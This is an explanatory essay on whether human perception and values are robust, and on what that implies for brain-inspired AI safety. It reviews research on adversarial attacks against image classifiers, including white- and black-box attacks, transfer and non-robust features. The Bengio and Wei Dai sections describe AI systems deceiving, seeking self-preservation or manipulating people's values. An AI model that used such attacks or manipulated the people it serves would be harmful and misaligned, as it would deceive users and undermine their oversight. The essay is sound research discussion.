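# How robust human cognition is, and what that means for brain-inspired AI safety

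## Robustness and the argument for copying the brain

Brain-inspired AI safety looks to neuroscience for ways to make artificial intelligence less dangerous. It starts from the observation that people usually go on seeing, moving and deciding sensibly when their surroundings change, while many AI systems do not. For example, ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, correctly labels a photograph of a chihuahua. When an attacker adds a pattern of noise too faint for a person to notice, the network labels the picture "microwave" with high confidence, while people still see a chihuahua. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) use this example in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* to support their proposal that neuroscientists should find out what protects the brain from such mistakes and engineers should build it into machines.

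The proposal to copy the brain depends on human cognition being robust where machines fail. Yet people misjudge the lengths of lines, change their minds when someone rewords a question, and make serious errors in situations their training did not cover. How much these failings matter to the proposal depends on what kind they are.

### Definitions

Robustness means maintaining performance when inputs differ from the usual ones, whether by chance or by design. Mineault and colleagues use a broader definition, under which a robust agent also fails gracefully, explores unknown surroundings safely and keeps track of its own uncertainty.

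An input is out of distribution when it differs systematically from the inputs a system or person learned from. For example, the first icy road is out of distribution for a driver who learned in a hot country.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately optimised to cause a mistake. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), describes a typical case in which an image is changed, perhaps too slightly for a person to see, so that the model gives the answer the attacker chose while people still recognise the original object. Some definitions make that last condition essential. Mineault and colleagues, for example, write that inscrutability to humans defines adversarial examples. Taken literally, this makes human robustness true by definition, because an altered image that fooled people would no longer count. A definition that leaves out people's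 reactions avoids this circularity. Under such a definition, an adversarial example can be perceptible, and only experiments can show whether it fools people.

Researchers limit the attacker with a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change that the attacker may make to an image. They measure the change in two common ways. If δ₁, δ₂, … are the changes to the individual pixel values, then

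- the L∞ size is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|;
- the L2 size is the overall length of the change, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …).

In a grey image of four pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 255, an attack that shifts every pixel by 2 has an L∞ size of 2 and an L2 size of √(4 + 4 + 4 + 4) = 4. An attack that shifts only one pixel, by 4, has the same L2 size but twice the L∞ size. The gap is much wider in real images. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 values, and shifting each of them by one step in 255 is very hard to see. On a scale from 0 to 1, this shift has an L∞ size of about 0.004 but an L2 size of about 1.52. An L2 budget of 1.52 would also let an attacker change two values from 0 to 1. A figure for ε therefore means little without the name of the measure, and a finding of robustness holds only for the measure and budget that the experimenters used.

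What the attacker knows also matters. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and can calculate which changes will raise its error fastest. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that knowledge and either queries the model and studies its answers, or builds an adversarial example against a different model and tries it on the target. If the second method works, the example is said to transfer. Transfer is especially important in research on people because nobody has a full description of a living human brain, which rules out a white-box attack. People have therefore never faced the hardest test that researchers routinely give machines. NIST observes that the field has a history of publishing defences that did well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. Likewise, a person who resists an image optimised against a neural network may still fail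 against a stronger attack.

The main defence for machines is adversarial training. Developers repeatedly generate adversarial examples during training, label them correctly and train the model on them, until they have a "robustified" model whose answers stay stable under attack. NIST counts adversarial training among the most promising defences, but also reports that it reduces accuracy and describes the trade-off between accuracy and robustness as inherent.

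### Four kinds of human failure

Writers on human fallibility often group together failures that have little in common. People make errors on unfamiliar inputs, as when a pilot meets an instrument fault that no simulator session covered. They may also make errors on optimised inputs, such as a photograph altered pixel by pixel to mislead them. They experience illusions, which are systematic, repeatable gaps between what they perceive and what is there. A few ordinary lines on paper can produce an illusion. People also make inconsistent choices when the same options are described differently, which psychologists call a framing effect. For example, a patient may accept an operation when the surgeon gives the survival rate but refuse it when given the matching death rate.

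Strictly, only errors on unfamiliar inputs are out of distribution. The kinds of lines in an illusion are familiar to the viewer, and the surgeon's words are everyday ones. The optimised photograph is harder to classify because it differs only slightly from an ordinary picture but contains a pattern that no camera would produce by accident.

The classification limits what we can conclude from each finding. An illusion is an error under familiar conditions, so it is evidence that human perception is sometimes inaccurate, but not that it fails when conditions change. Similarly, we can't predict how someone will respond to a loaded question from how well they recognize blurred photographs. For an engineer who wants to copy the brain, errors under familiar conditions may be more troublesome than errors that appear only when conditions change, because the copy would make them every day.

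### The argument in five premises

The argument for copying the brain needs five premises:

1. People are robust in situations where AI is not.
2. Identifiable features of the brain explain that robustness.
3. Copying those features into a machine transfers the robustness.
4. Human failures do not come along with the copied features, or designers can leave them out.
5. The resulting AI is safer.

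Any of these can fail even if those above it hold. People might owe their robustness to their bodies, their long childhoods and the colleagues who correct them, rather than to any feature an engineer could isolate. A feature that helps a brain might have no effect in an artificial network. Robustness is also not the same as safety, because a system with harmful goals is more dangerous if it keeps working under all conditions than if it breaks down.

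*NeuroAI for AI Safety* contains the fullest statement of the argument. Fifteen researchers posted this roadmap in November 2024 and revised it in April 2025. They follow a scheme that the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2018, which divides technical safety into robustness, specification (the system does what people mean, even where their words are ambiguous) and assurance (people can check that it works as intended). Their claims about people cover all three, so their argument depends only partly on robustness.

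### What the roadmap claims about robustness

The roadmap gives a good deal of evidence about how robust machines are. Researchers have found the weakness in large language models and in KataGo, a program that plays Go at a superhuman level, as well as in image recognition. Bigger models and more data help, but much less than one might hope. According to Mineault and colleagues, the most robust networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small images, took about as much computing power to train as GPT-3.5 and still did worse than people. They also cite a forecast that human-level robustness on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, would take several orders of magnitude more computing power than GPT-4.

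Chance variation poses a different problem because there is too much of it for training data to cover. Developers can train a self-driving car on millions of journeys and still have no example of a child running into the road in a snowstorm beside a broken traffic light. The number of such combinations grows exponentially with the number of conditions that can vary. According to the roadmap, people cope because they represent a scene as parts that they can recombine. Somebody who has separate concepts of colour and shape can recognise a pink elephant without having seen one.

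The authors explain why brains have this ability and networks lack it by distinguishing robust from non-robust features. Suppose an animal's outline and a faint texture in the pixels both predict the correct label in a training set. Both features work equally well on similar pictures, but if the camera changes or an attacker adjusts the pixels, only the outline still predicts the label. Non-robust features far outnumber robust ones, and ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the label, so networks learn many non-robust ones. On this account, animals rely on robust features because evolution, over an immensely long time, kept the visual systems whose built-in assumptions worked in the real world.

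This is a reason to expect that brains contain something worth copying, but we can't tell from it what that something is. One of the roadmap's authors wrote a short version of the argument for the magazine The Transmitter, *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, which lists why people resist adversarial examples among the questions neuroscience has yet to answer. Premise 2 is therefore a research programme at present, and its proponents describe it as one.

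The human side of premise 1 also has thinner support than the machine side. Mineault and colleagues state flatly, citing six references, that humans and other primates "are not sensitive to adversarial examples". Elsewhere in the roadmap, they say that large experiments still have to measure the geometry of human robustness, meaning how far and in which directions an image must change before people misread it. People may well be far more robust than networks, but Mineault and colleagues could not say by how much or against which kinds of change.

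### "Are Humans Safe?"

The roadmap addresses the obvious objection that humans are a strange model for safety in a box titled "Are Humans Safe?" Mineault and colleagues answer that humans mostly aren't, citing war, systematic bias, failures to cooperate across social boundaries, favouritism towards family and political allies, and mental shortcuts that leave people open to manipulation. They concede that a naive copy of the brain's architecture would reproduce its weaknesses as well as its strengths. They think copying an admirable person, such as Gandhi, would not solve the problem, and they point to unresolved questions about identity and values. They add that even a faithful copy can turn out differently from the original if it gets different inputs, as identical twins do.

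They propose selective emulation, which means copying chosen beneficial properties of the brain and leaving out its known flaws. Their candidates are the robustness of perception and the capacity for cooperation, including theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. The Transmitter essay makes the same point: "We don't have to import brains wholesale."

Selective emulation makes premise 4 plausible, but it requires designers to separate the brain's useful properties from its flaws, and the roadmap's own account of the brain suggests that this will be difficult. The roadmap uses the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem that a brain solves (the computational level), the procedure and representations it uses to solve the problem (the algorithmic level) and the cells and connections that carry out the procedure (the implementation level). It says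 that selection is most straightforward at the computational and algorithmic levels. It also warns that betting heavily on only one of those levels may miss details that drive robustness, because it is hard to predict which properties of the brain are critical. So designers can most easily leave out flaws at a high level of abstraction, where they are also most likely to leave out whatever made the brain robust. They would miss less at the level of cells, but there the roadmap offers only the hope that future tools for reading and steering complex networks will allow some selection, which it calls speculative.

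Selecting only the brain's strengths to copy also assumes that they can be separated from its flaws. But one mechanism might produce both. For example, a tendency to fill in missing information might help people see in fog but mislead them when they look at a line drawing. An engineer could not then copy the strength without the flaw. The roadmap does not show that strengths and flaws can be separated, but experiments on machines that already resemble people in some respect could test this.

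### Computations, neural data and behaviour

"Copying the brain" covers three different activities, and they differ in what they require and in how human failings could get in.

Engineers who copy computations work out what some part of the brain does and write their own version of it. Among the roadmap's proposals, this approach includes attempts to infer what the brain is optimising and to build better models of human reasoning as computer programs. The resulting system contains what its designers put in, including their misunderstandings, and a human bias carries over only if it is part of the computation itself. The drawback is that engineers must understand the computation before they can copy it.

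Copying neural data requires much less understanding. Engineers record the activity of neurons and train a network to reproduce it. The roadmap's main example is the "sensory digital twin", a network that predicts how neurons in an animal's visual system will respond to a picture. A shared core turns the picture into a set of features, and a separate set of weights for each neuron combines those features into a predicted firing rate. From ten published studies, Mineault and colleagues estimate how much recording time is needed to capture 80% of the predictable variation in a neuron's responses. Their estimates are about 3 hours for the first visual area of a macaque's cortex, 8 hours for the same area in a mouse, and 26 hours for V4, an area further along the macaque's visual pathway. They call this a best case, since the test pictures generally resembled the training pictures. The safety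 argument needs the twin to match the brain on unfamiliar inputs, which such tests don't measure. Some experiments, and Mineault and colleagues' own simulations, do report gains in robustness from training on neural data or on a stand-in for it. But the recordings also include the activity behind the animal's perceptual errors, and nobody has labelled which activity that is.

Copying behaviour means training a system on what people say, choose or look at. Language models that learn from human text are the largest example. Other systems learn from people's judgements of which pictures are alike, or from where their eyes rest. The roadmap warns that a network can match human answers by a shortcut of its own and then fail badly out of distribution. The hope is that brain recordings would constrain how a system reaches its answer as well as the answer itself. Behaviour, however, is far cheaper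 to collect. Speech carries about 39 bits of information per second, and one estimate puts a wide range of other human actions at no more than 10 bits per second. Electrodes inside the human cortex have yielded roughly 7 to 13. The roadmap accepts that brain data would need a niche, either where behaviour cannot supply the information, as with hidden intentions, or where recordings are cheaper per bit. Training on behaviour is also the most direct way to pass on human failings. A model that learns from choices containing a framing effect is trained to reproduce that effect, unless someone filters it out beforehand.

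### Human-like errors as a goal

In one chapter of the roadmap, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that AI should acquire its abilities in roughly the order in which evolution produced them, from movement control to abstract thought. He expects this to reduce what he calls alien errors, mistakes that no person or animal would make. Examples include an image classifier that labels a cow on sand a "camel" because it gives too much weight to the background, and a driverless Tesla that crashed into a parked private jet on its way to its owner. Developers can correct each such error once they know of it, but there will always be more. Zador wants machines to make only the "right" mistakes, those that a person or at least an animal might make. He argues that a self-driving car with a better safety record than human drivers would still be unacceptable if its rare errors included swerving off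 the road and hitting a child playing in a yard.

On this view premise 4 hardly matters, because human failures are welcome if they replace stranger ones. The view has some merit, since people have long experience of human error and have built rules, training and insurance around it. But familiarity helps only if somebody notices the error. A supervisor subject to the same illusion or framing effect as the machine will tend to approve its mistake, whereas an alien error at least looks wrong to the supervisor.

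### Whole brain emulation

The most thorough form of copying is whole brain emulation, a simulation of a human brain in such detail that it behaves as the original would. Mineault and colleagues report three reasons the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in 2014 for thinking it a safer route to general AI than the alternatives. First, people and an emulation could understand each other by reasoning about each other as people already do. Second, an emulation would inherit human motives and values. Third, progress would be slow and easy to foresee because the method needs enormous investment in scanning and recording equipment, whereas a scientific insight could suddenly speed up other routes.

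The roadmap finds flaws in all three. People may be unable to follow a mind that runs much faster than theirs. An emulation that inherits human motives may inherit aggression and the pursuit of power along with the better ones. Progress could speed up after all if crude simulations helped to build better ones. In reply, it argues that an emulation only has to be safer than whatever developers would otherwise build, not absolutely safe.

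Bostrom's three reasons rest on familiarity, shared values and the pace of development, not on robustness. The roadmap adds out-of-distribution robustness to the list of things that an emulation might inherit, and suggests that if emulations fail, they may fail in more human-like ways. Selective emulation gives little help in leaving out the brain's flaws, since the point of the method is to reproduce the brain without first understanding which parts do what.

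Cost has so far kept the question theoretical. Simulating a brain requires at least its connectome, the complete map of its neurons and their connections. Mineault and colleagues extrapolate from an estimate for the mouse that mapping a human connectome by electron microscopy would cost 20 to 59 trillion dollars, mostly to pay people to check the computer's tracing of each cell. They think newer optical methods that tag every neuron with a molecular barcode might reduce the cost to less than a billion dollars and the wait to less than ten years. Even then, the map would show which neurons connect but, in most cases, not how strongly. Mineault and colleagues also discuss a cheaper substitute, the embodied digital twin, which imitates a person's or an animal's behaviour and brain activity in a simulated body without reproducing every cell. The hope is that brain data and a body would narrow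 the range of possible systems towards the safe ones. They write that whether this premise is correct "will need careful examination".

### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Later authors have kept the argument's structure but changed its contents. Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, name three components that brains have and current language models lack: a close link between prediction and action, a hierarchy of reusable parts, and episodic memory, the memory of particular events. They argue that adding these components could make AI safer, easier to interpret and more human-like. To illustrate the missing link to action, they note that a language model can produce the sentence "This avocado is soft" but has never pressed an avocado and felt it give. In the brain, areas that issue a movement command send a copy of it to areas that predict the resulting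 sensations, so each movement tests a prediction. Rao and colleagues believe that this grounding lets people reject imagined events that violate basic physics, and that its absence helps to explain why language models confidently state falsehoods.

This is more specific about premise 2 than the roadmap is. It still leaves premise 3 open, because a component that performs this function in an animal may not perform it when engineers attach it to a language model.

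Two papers from a workshop convened by the US National Science Foundation in August 2025 differ on how much of premise 1 still holds. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), the workshop report published in January 2026, describes AI models as fragile on many cognitive tasks and upset by "minor perturbations to which humans are robust". A later paper with a longer version of the same title (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026), in its October 2026 draft, grants that the leading language models have become "impressively robust" within language, where they cope with paraphrase, ambiguity and odd formatting, and that image and audio generation are becoming more robust too. The remaining brittleness is mostly in physical tasks. Self-driving systems still fail in rare situations, sometimes fatally, and robot hands fail when an object differs modestly from those in training.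 The concession covers variation that arises by chance but not inputs optimised by an attacker, so it narrows premise 1 without removing it.

Zador and colleagues want above all to copy the brain's layered control. When a person turns her head, a reflex moves her eyes the other way within about 10 milliseconds, which keeps her gaze steady. The cortex is far too slow to take part. If new glasses make the reflex inaccurate, the cerebellum detects the slipping image, corrects the reflex over hours or days, and passes the corrected setting to a faster circuit. Slow learning thus sits above quick, dependable responses. Zador and colleagues recommend the same arrangement for robots, with lower layers that engineers can prove safe and upper layers that learn. This is a pure case of copying computations, because the robot takes over a design principle, and it is hard to see how a framing effect or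 a prejudice could come with it. For the same reason, the proposal offers little to those who want AI to share human judgement.

Fellous and colleagues argue that engineers should copy a brain structure only when they have a definite hypothesis about why it makes the brain resilient. They also suggest studying human failures as warnings, such as pathological altruism, in which people do harm while meaning well. They put the lack of theory first in their list of the field's weaknesses, since there are no theorems or guarantees about what brain-inspired systems will do.

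The sharpest criticism concerns premise 5. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI research has modeled its systems on human cognition for decades, and that this is a source of the danger. Humans combine intelligence (understanding the world) with agency (acting on the world to pursue goals). They also deceive and behave immorally when it serves their interests. The paper argues that a machine with superhuman abilities could be a serious danger even if its drive for self-preservation or its moral flaws were no greater than an ordinary person's. Greater robustness would not reduce that danger, and might make the machine harder to stop.

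Bengio and colleagues' alternative, Scientist AI, would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. It would explain human behaviour rather than imitate it. This proposal conflicts with that of Rao and colleagues, who count the lack of a sense of agency among language models' defects and want to repair it. But Bengio and colleagues also draw selectively on human cognition. They take their inspiration from "a platonic and idealized version of a scientist", keeping the practice of forming explanations and weighing them against evidence but leaving out scientists' motives.

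## Theoretical reasons to expect human failures

The argument for copying the brain starts from the premise that people are robust where AI is not. Several theoretical arguments suggest that people still fail in ways nobody has noticed yet. The most precise begins with the errors a system makes when random noise covers a picture.

### Errors in noise and errors nearby

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that if an image classifier sometimes errs under random noise, we should expect it to misclassify some images very close to the clean image as well. On this view, adversarial examples need no explanation beyond the classifier's imperfect performance in noise.

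To see why, treat an image as a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value. The images the classifier gets wrong form a region called the error set. In the simplest case, this region is a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of a flat boundary. Let d be the distance from the clean image to that boundary. Now add noise by shifting each pixel value independently by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

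Noise that runs parallel to the boundary cannot carry the image across it, so only the component that points straight at the boundary matters. This component is a single number, and it follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ however many pixels the image has. The classifier errs when the component exceeds d. Its error rate μ is therefore

μ = Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Solving for the distance gives

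d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

When μ is below one half, Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative, so the distance comes out positive.

If noise with σ = 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 causes errors 1% of the time, the nearest error is about 0.23 away, because Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. This distance does not depend on the number of pixel values, n, but the L2 length of the noise does, and is typically σ√n. For 150,528 values, that is 0.1 × 388, or about 39. A random change of that length causes an error once in a hundred tries, while a change about 170 times shorter causes one every time if it is aimed at the nearest error. Spread evenly over the image, the shorter change would shift each value by less than a sixth of one 8-bit brightness step.

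The boundaries of real networks are not flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced 1% errors, then used a white-box attack to search for the nearest error. Most of the distances were close to the formula's predictions. For example, with noise of σ = 0.08, one network mistook about one in a thousand noisy copies of a panda image for a miniature poodle. The formula predicts a distance of 0.246 to the nearest such error, and the attack found one at 0.189. When the attack could target any wrong answer, it found one at only 0.024.

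The flat boundary is still an assumption. Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for an error set of any shape. It guarantees that at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, but it doesn't limit how far the clean image can be from one. For example, a classifier might err only when the total length of the noise passes a threshold. Random noise in so many dimensions nearly always has almost the same length, so a threshold just below 39 could produce errors on 1% of the noisy copies while leaving the clean image almost 39 away from any error. Real networks can also depart from the flat case. A network trained adversarially on handwritten digits became more robust to small changes without getting any better in noise.

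### Whether the argument applies to people

People also make errors in noise, so we can put human figures into the formula. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, asked people to sort noisy photographs of dogs into ten breeds. In preliminary tests, people were highly accurate even when the noise had a standard deviation of 100 on a 0 to 255 scale, or about 0.39 on a 0 to 1 scale. If "highly accurate" means 1% errors, the nearest image that people misclassify should be about 0.91 away. If it means 10%, the distance falls to about 0.50. In an image with 150,528 pixel values, a change of either size would alter each value by less than one brightness step on average, which nobody would see.

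This prediction looks too pessimistic. Zack M. Davis's essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) describes experiments in which optimised changes of length 30 altered people's answers, while random changes of the same length did not. The half-space formula implies that an attack about thirty times shorter should be enough. Perhaps such attacks exist but nobody can find them, because the search method that works on networks requires white-box access to their internals. But there is also a good reason to think that the formula doesn't apply.

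The argument depends on a fixed region of error. A typical image classifier always gives the same answer to the same image, but a person may not, because they may blink, lose concentration or press the wrong key, and because neurons respond a little differently each time. In a second experiment, reported in *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, Dodge and Karam (2017) showed people images from easy categories, such as elephants and flamingos, for a tenth of a second. The participants scored 99.3% on clean images, so their error rate without noise was close to the one in the worked example.

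Suppose someone presses the wrong key 1% of the time, whatever the picture. The formula still returns a distance, but no image reliably misleads this person. More generally, let p(x) be the probability that the person errs on image x. The measured error rate is the average of p(x), while an attacker wants an image where p(x) is above one half. If the average is 1%, the share of such images could be anything from zero to just under 2%.

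Psychologists can separate errors caused by the stimulus from errors caused by internal noise using the double-pass method, which *How Noisy is Lexical Decision?* applies to word recognition. People judge a series of stimuli and later judge the same series again. Errors caused by the stimulus should recur, while errors caused by internal noise occur independently on each pass. With two possible answers and a 10% error rate, a person's answers on the two passes would always match if every error came from the stimulus, but would match on only 82% of trials (0.9² + 0.1²) if every error came from internal noise. *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making* reports high ratios of internal to external noise in less practised observers, which suggests that internal noise causes a good part of ordinary people's errors, at least in simple visual tasks.

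To calculate a human distance, experimenters would have to show the same noisy photographs repeatedly and count only the errors that recur. Dodge and Karam did not design their experiments for this. They showed each picture at the highest noise level first and, once someone named it correctly, assumed success at every lower level. Even with the right error rate, the calculation would assume a flat boundary. People may instead resemble the classifier with a noise threshold, and fail only when noise overwhelms the picture.

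### Robust and non-robust features

The geometry predicts how close errors should be but not what a network responds to when it makes them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give an answer based on the distinction between robust and non-robust features, which the NeuroAI roadmap also uses. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1,

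- f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, so that the feature tends to agree with the label;
- f is robustly useful if the average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst allowed change δ to each image, turning f(x) into f(x + δ);
- f is useful but non-robust if it passes the first test and fails the second.

A feature can be highly predictive and very fragile, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that a faint pattern makes each of 150,528 pixel values 0.001 brighter or darker in one class and does the reverse in the other, while independent random variation in each value has a standard deviation of 0.1. A single value is almost useless for predicting the class, but a classifier that adds up all the values with the right signs would err only about once in 20,000 images. An attacker who shifts every value by one brightness step (about 0.004) against the pattern reverses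 the classifier's answer nearly every time. Adversarial training discourages reliance on such a pattern because it reduces the error under the worst allowed change, not just the average error.

To show that patterns like this exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. For each image, they picked a target class at random or by a fixed rule that mapped each class to another. They altered the image slightly until a standard network classified it as the target class, then used that class as the label. A picture that people see as a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained new networks on these images alone and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

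| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. Under the fixed rule, everything people could see in the training images pointed to the wrong class, yet the networks still learned something that worked on normal photographs. The faint patterns must therefore carry real information about the classes. In a companion experiment, the researchers made training images that kept only the features a robustified model used. Networks trained in the ordinary way on these images became considerably more robust.

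The account does not cover every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one set of network weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already accepted that such cases exist. The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), suggests that some non-robust features may be artefacts, predictive patterns that the network's own processing creates, much as a camera lens creates flare. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of meaningful ones, such as a cat's whiskers.

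Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial examples transfer between networks because the networks learn similar non-robust features. In their tests, transferred attacks most often fooled the types of network that learned most from the mislabelled images. On this account, if an attack doesn't transfer to people, then people don't use those features in the same way. People may still have non-robust features of their own, which an attack built against a network would miss. If the whiskers proposal is right, those features could even be parts of the cues that people consciously rely on.

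Some evidence suggests that human vision favours robust features. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that people rely heavily on shape, edges and the boundaries of surfaces, which small attacks barely change. *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks* (2022) tested people with images generated from a robustified model. People could not tell these images from the originals when they were shown slightly more than 30 degrees from the centre of gaze. This suggests that robustified models and peripheral vision share some features, but it does not show how people would respond to an attack on those features.

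### What evolution could and could not prepare people for

The NeuroAI roadmap attributes animals' reliance on robust features to evolution. Buckner traces the idea to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that some features seem natural to us because tracking them helped our ancestors survive and reproduce.

Ford and colleagues' results give this argument some support. Networks they trained on noisy images became moderately harder to attack, even though their training included no attacks. Dim light, fog and the brain's own noise could have had a similar effect on animals. The benefit seems to extend beyond the conditions our ancestors met, since *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) reports that human vision copes with artificial distortions that people are unlikely to have seen before. But protecting a network against one kind of change can make it more vulnerable to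 another. On images with severely altered contrast, an adversarially trained network scored 55%, compared with 86% for an ordinary one. Selection also favors perception that works well enough on average, and many illusions may result from relying on guesses that are usually right.

Evolution has included adversaries. *Coevolution of Camouflage* (Reynolds, 2023) simulates prey whose colouring evolves to match photographs of natural backgrounds while predators evolve and learn to find them, and both sides improve. Other animals deceive more actively. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* gives the example of the ringlet butterfly, whose wing eyespots stun predators and work on many different observers in many conditions.

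These contests are between populations. Each trial of a wing pattern takes a butterfly's lifetime, and the only feedback is whether the animal lives to breed. A successful pattern has to exploit a weakness that many birds share, and selection on birds can reduce shared weaknesses. An opponent that optimises against one person could instead show them thousands of inputs, measure every response and keep whatever moves the responses in the intended direction. The weakness it finds might exist in nobody else, in which case there would have been no selection pressure to remove it. Even if everyone had the weakness, selection could not remove it within the victim's lifetime.

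### Wei Dai's argument about human values

The computer engineer Wei Dai extends the worry from perception to values. Dai argues that we can think of a person as a collection of modules similar to those in machine learning, built by evolution with little foresight. Learned systems often fail on unfamiliar or optimised inputs, and Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be different. Our values may make sense only within a small, hard-to-define region of possible situations and give essentially random answers outside it. This is a stronger claim than that people have occasional bugs, because it implies that human values would fail in most possible situations.

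Dai expects advanced AI to push people out of that region even when it is trying to help. AI could give people power, or put them in new situations, faster than they can develop morally. It could create far more addictive versions of video games and social media. An AI that searched for whatever people would most like might in effect be searching for adversarial examples to their values. An AI asked for moral guidance might find arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong.

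Dai thinks deliberate manipulation would be worse, because attack is easier than defence. An attacker can easily measure success by checking whether the target has adopted the desired values, but a defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information, and nobody knows how to specify that difference. Cutting off all outside contact would stop the manipulation, but it would also stop the conversations through which people's values improve. Dai's November 2025 list of open problems, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, still includes both AI manipulation of people and the effect of new situations on them.

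The argument is an analogy, and it is weakest on what counts as an error. The noise argument concerns images, which have a correct label and a measurable distance from other images, but it is unclear what it would mean for someone's values to be mistaken. One participant in the online discussion objected that a person's values are themselves the standard, so they can't fail to match it. Dai replied that some values are plainly more arbitrary than others. A value someone acquired because a cosmic ray struck their brain has less claim on them than one they have held since childhood or can justify by careful argument, and values extrapolated at random into alien situations seem more like the first kind. That seems a reasonable answer, but it makes the question of when values fail a philosophical one that experiments alone can't settle.

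Other participants replied that people have defences that an image classifier lacks, such as slow reflection. Snap moral judgements might well be terrible in a strange new world, but explicit reasoning has already worked in environments very different from the ones it evolved in. An experiment that Davis recounts in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* shows what reasoning can add. Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to separate points on two concentric spheres in many dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After a million examples, it made no errors on ten million new points, but it would still assign some points on each sphere to the other. A person could notice the two radii after seeing far fewer points, and a rule based on the radii would classify every point correctly. Dai accepts that reasoning may eventually reach the right answer, but thinks it can be wrong for a long time and that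 only a minority of people may reason well enough to reach that answer.

A second defence is the cross-check between intuition and reasoning. When the two disagree, people feel confused, which can warn them that something is wrong. Dai grants that this stops a good deal of manipulation by other people, but doubts that it would withstand much stronger optimisation. The two can err in the same direction, as when people reason their way to what they already want to believe, or one can overrule the other. Cults and conspiracy theories may be cases where ordinary human persuaders have already defeated this check. It is also unclear what a person should do after noticing the confusion.

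People can also correct one another. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* argues that individual visual systems generalise poorly to new kinds of input, and that people cope because some of them experiment, reflect and pass on what they learn. If so, much of human robustness comes from language and culture rather than from any one brain. Correction works best when people make different mistakes. Friends who share an upbringing may share its blind spots, much as networks trained on similar data fail on the same adversarial examples. A manipulator can also prevent correction by working on one person privately, so that friends never hear the argument.

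## People and machines tested on the same altered images

The most direct way to compare the robustness of people and machines is to show both the same altered images and count their errors. Robert Geirhos and colleagues at the University of Tübingen ran a series of these experiments, and within three years the results had largely reversed.

### The human lead and how it shrank

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, altered photographs in twelve ways, including blur, noise, rotation and reduced contrast. Most experiments had five or six participants, who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern for another 200, and then clicked on one of 16 categories such as dog, car or chair. Three networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs did the same task. The brief display and the noise pattern were meant to make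 the comparison fairer by limiting feedback in the brain, where later areas send signals back to earlier ones. This feedback takes time, and standard image networks lack it because they pass a picture through their layers once, from input to output.

People and networks did about equally well on grey or falsely coloured pictures. People did better on every other alteration, by a little for low contrast and by a lot for noise, blur and rotation. Their errors also differed. In heavy noise, ResNet-152 labelled almost every image a bottle, while people's answers stayed spread fairly evenly across the categories.

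The researchers then trained new networks on altered pictures. A network trained on one alteration outperformed people on it, but the training hardly improved its performance on others. After training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, a network did no better than chance on uniform noise, which makes each pixel slightly brighter or darker at random. The two kinds of noise look much alike to people. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a carnival parade, where people can recognise what is behind a shower of confetti even if they have never been in one before.

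In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with 90 people, 52 models and 17 sets of altered images. The best models now beat people on 12 of the sets. People still led on blurred pictures and four new sets: sketches, silhouettes, line drawings and "cue conflict" images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Averaged over all the sets, the Noisy Student model scored 82.9%, well above people, while an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 55.9%.

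Most of the improvement came from more training data. A network with the same ResNet-50 design scored 67.7% after training that drew on 940 million images instead of ImageNet's 1.3 million. Adversarial training instead made networks slightly worse at handling these random alterations. Geirhos and colleagues found the benefit of sheer data "intellectually disappointing", given how many ideas neuroscience had offered for better designs. The result also weakens the case for copying the brain, because engineers closed the gap on most of these alterations without doing so.

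### Error consistency

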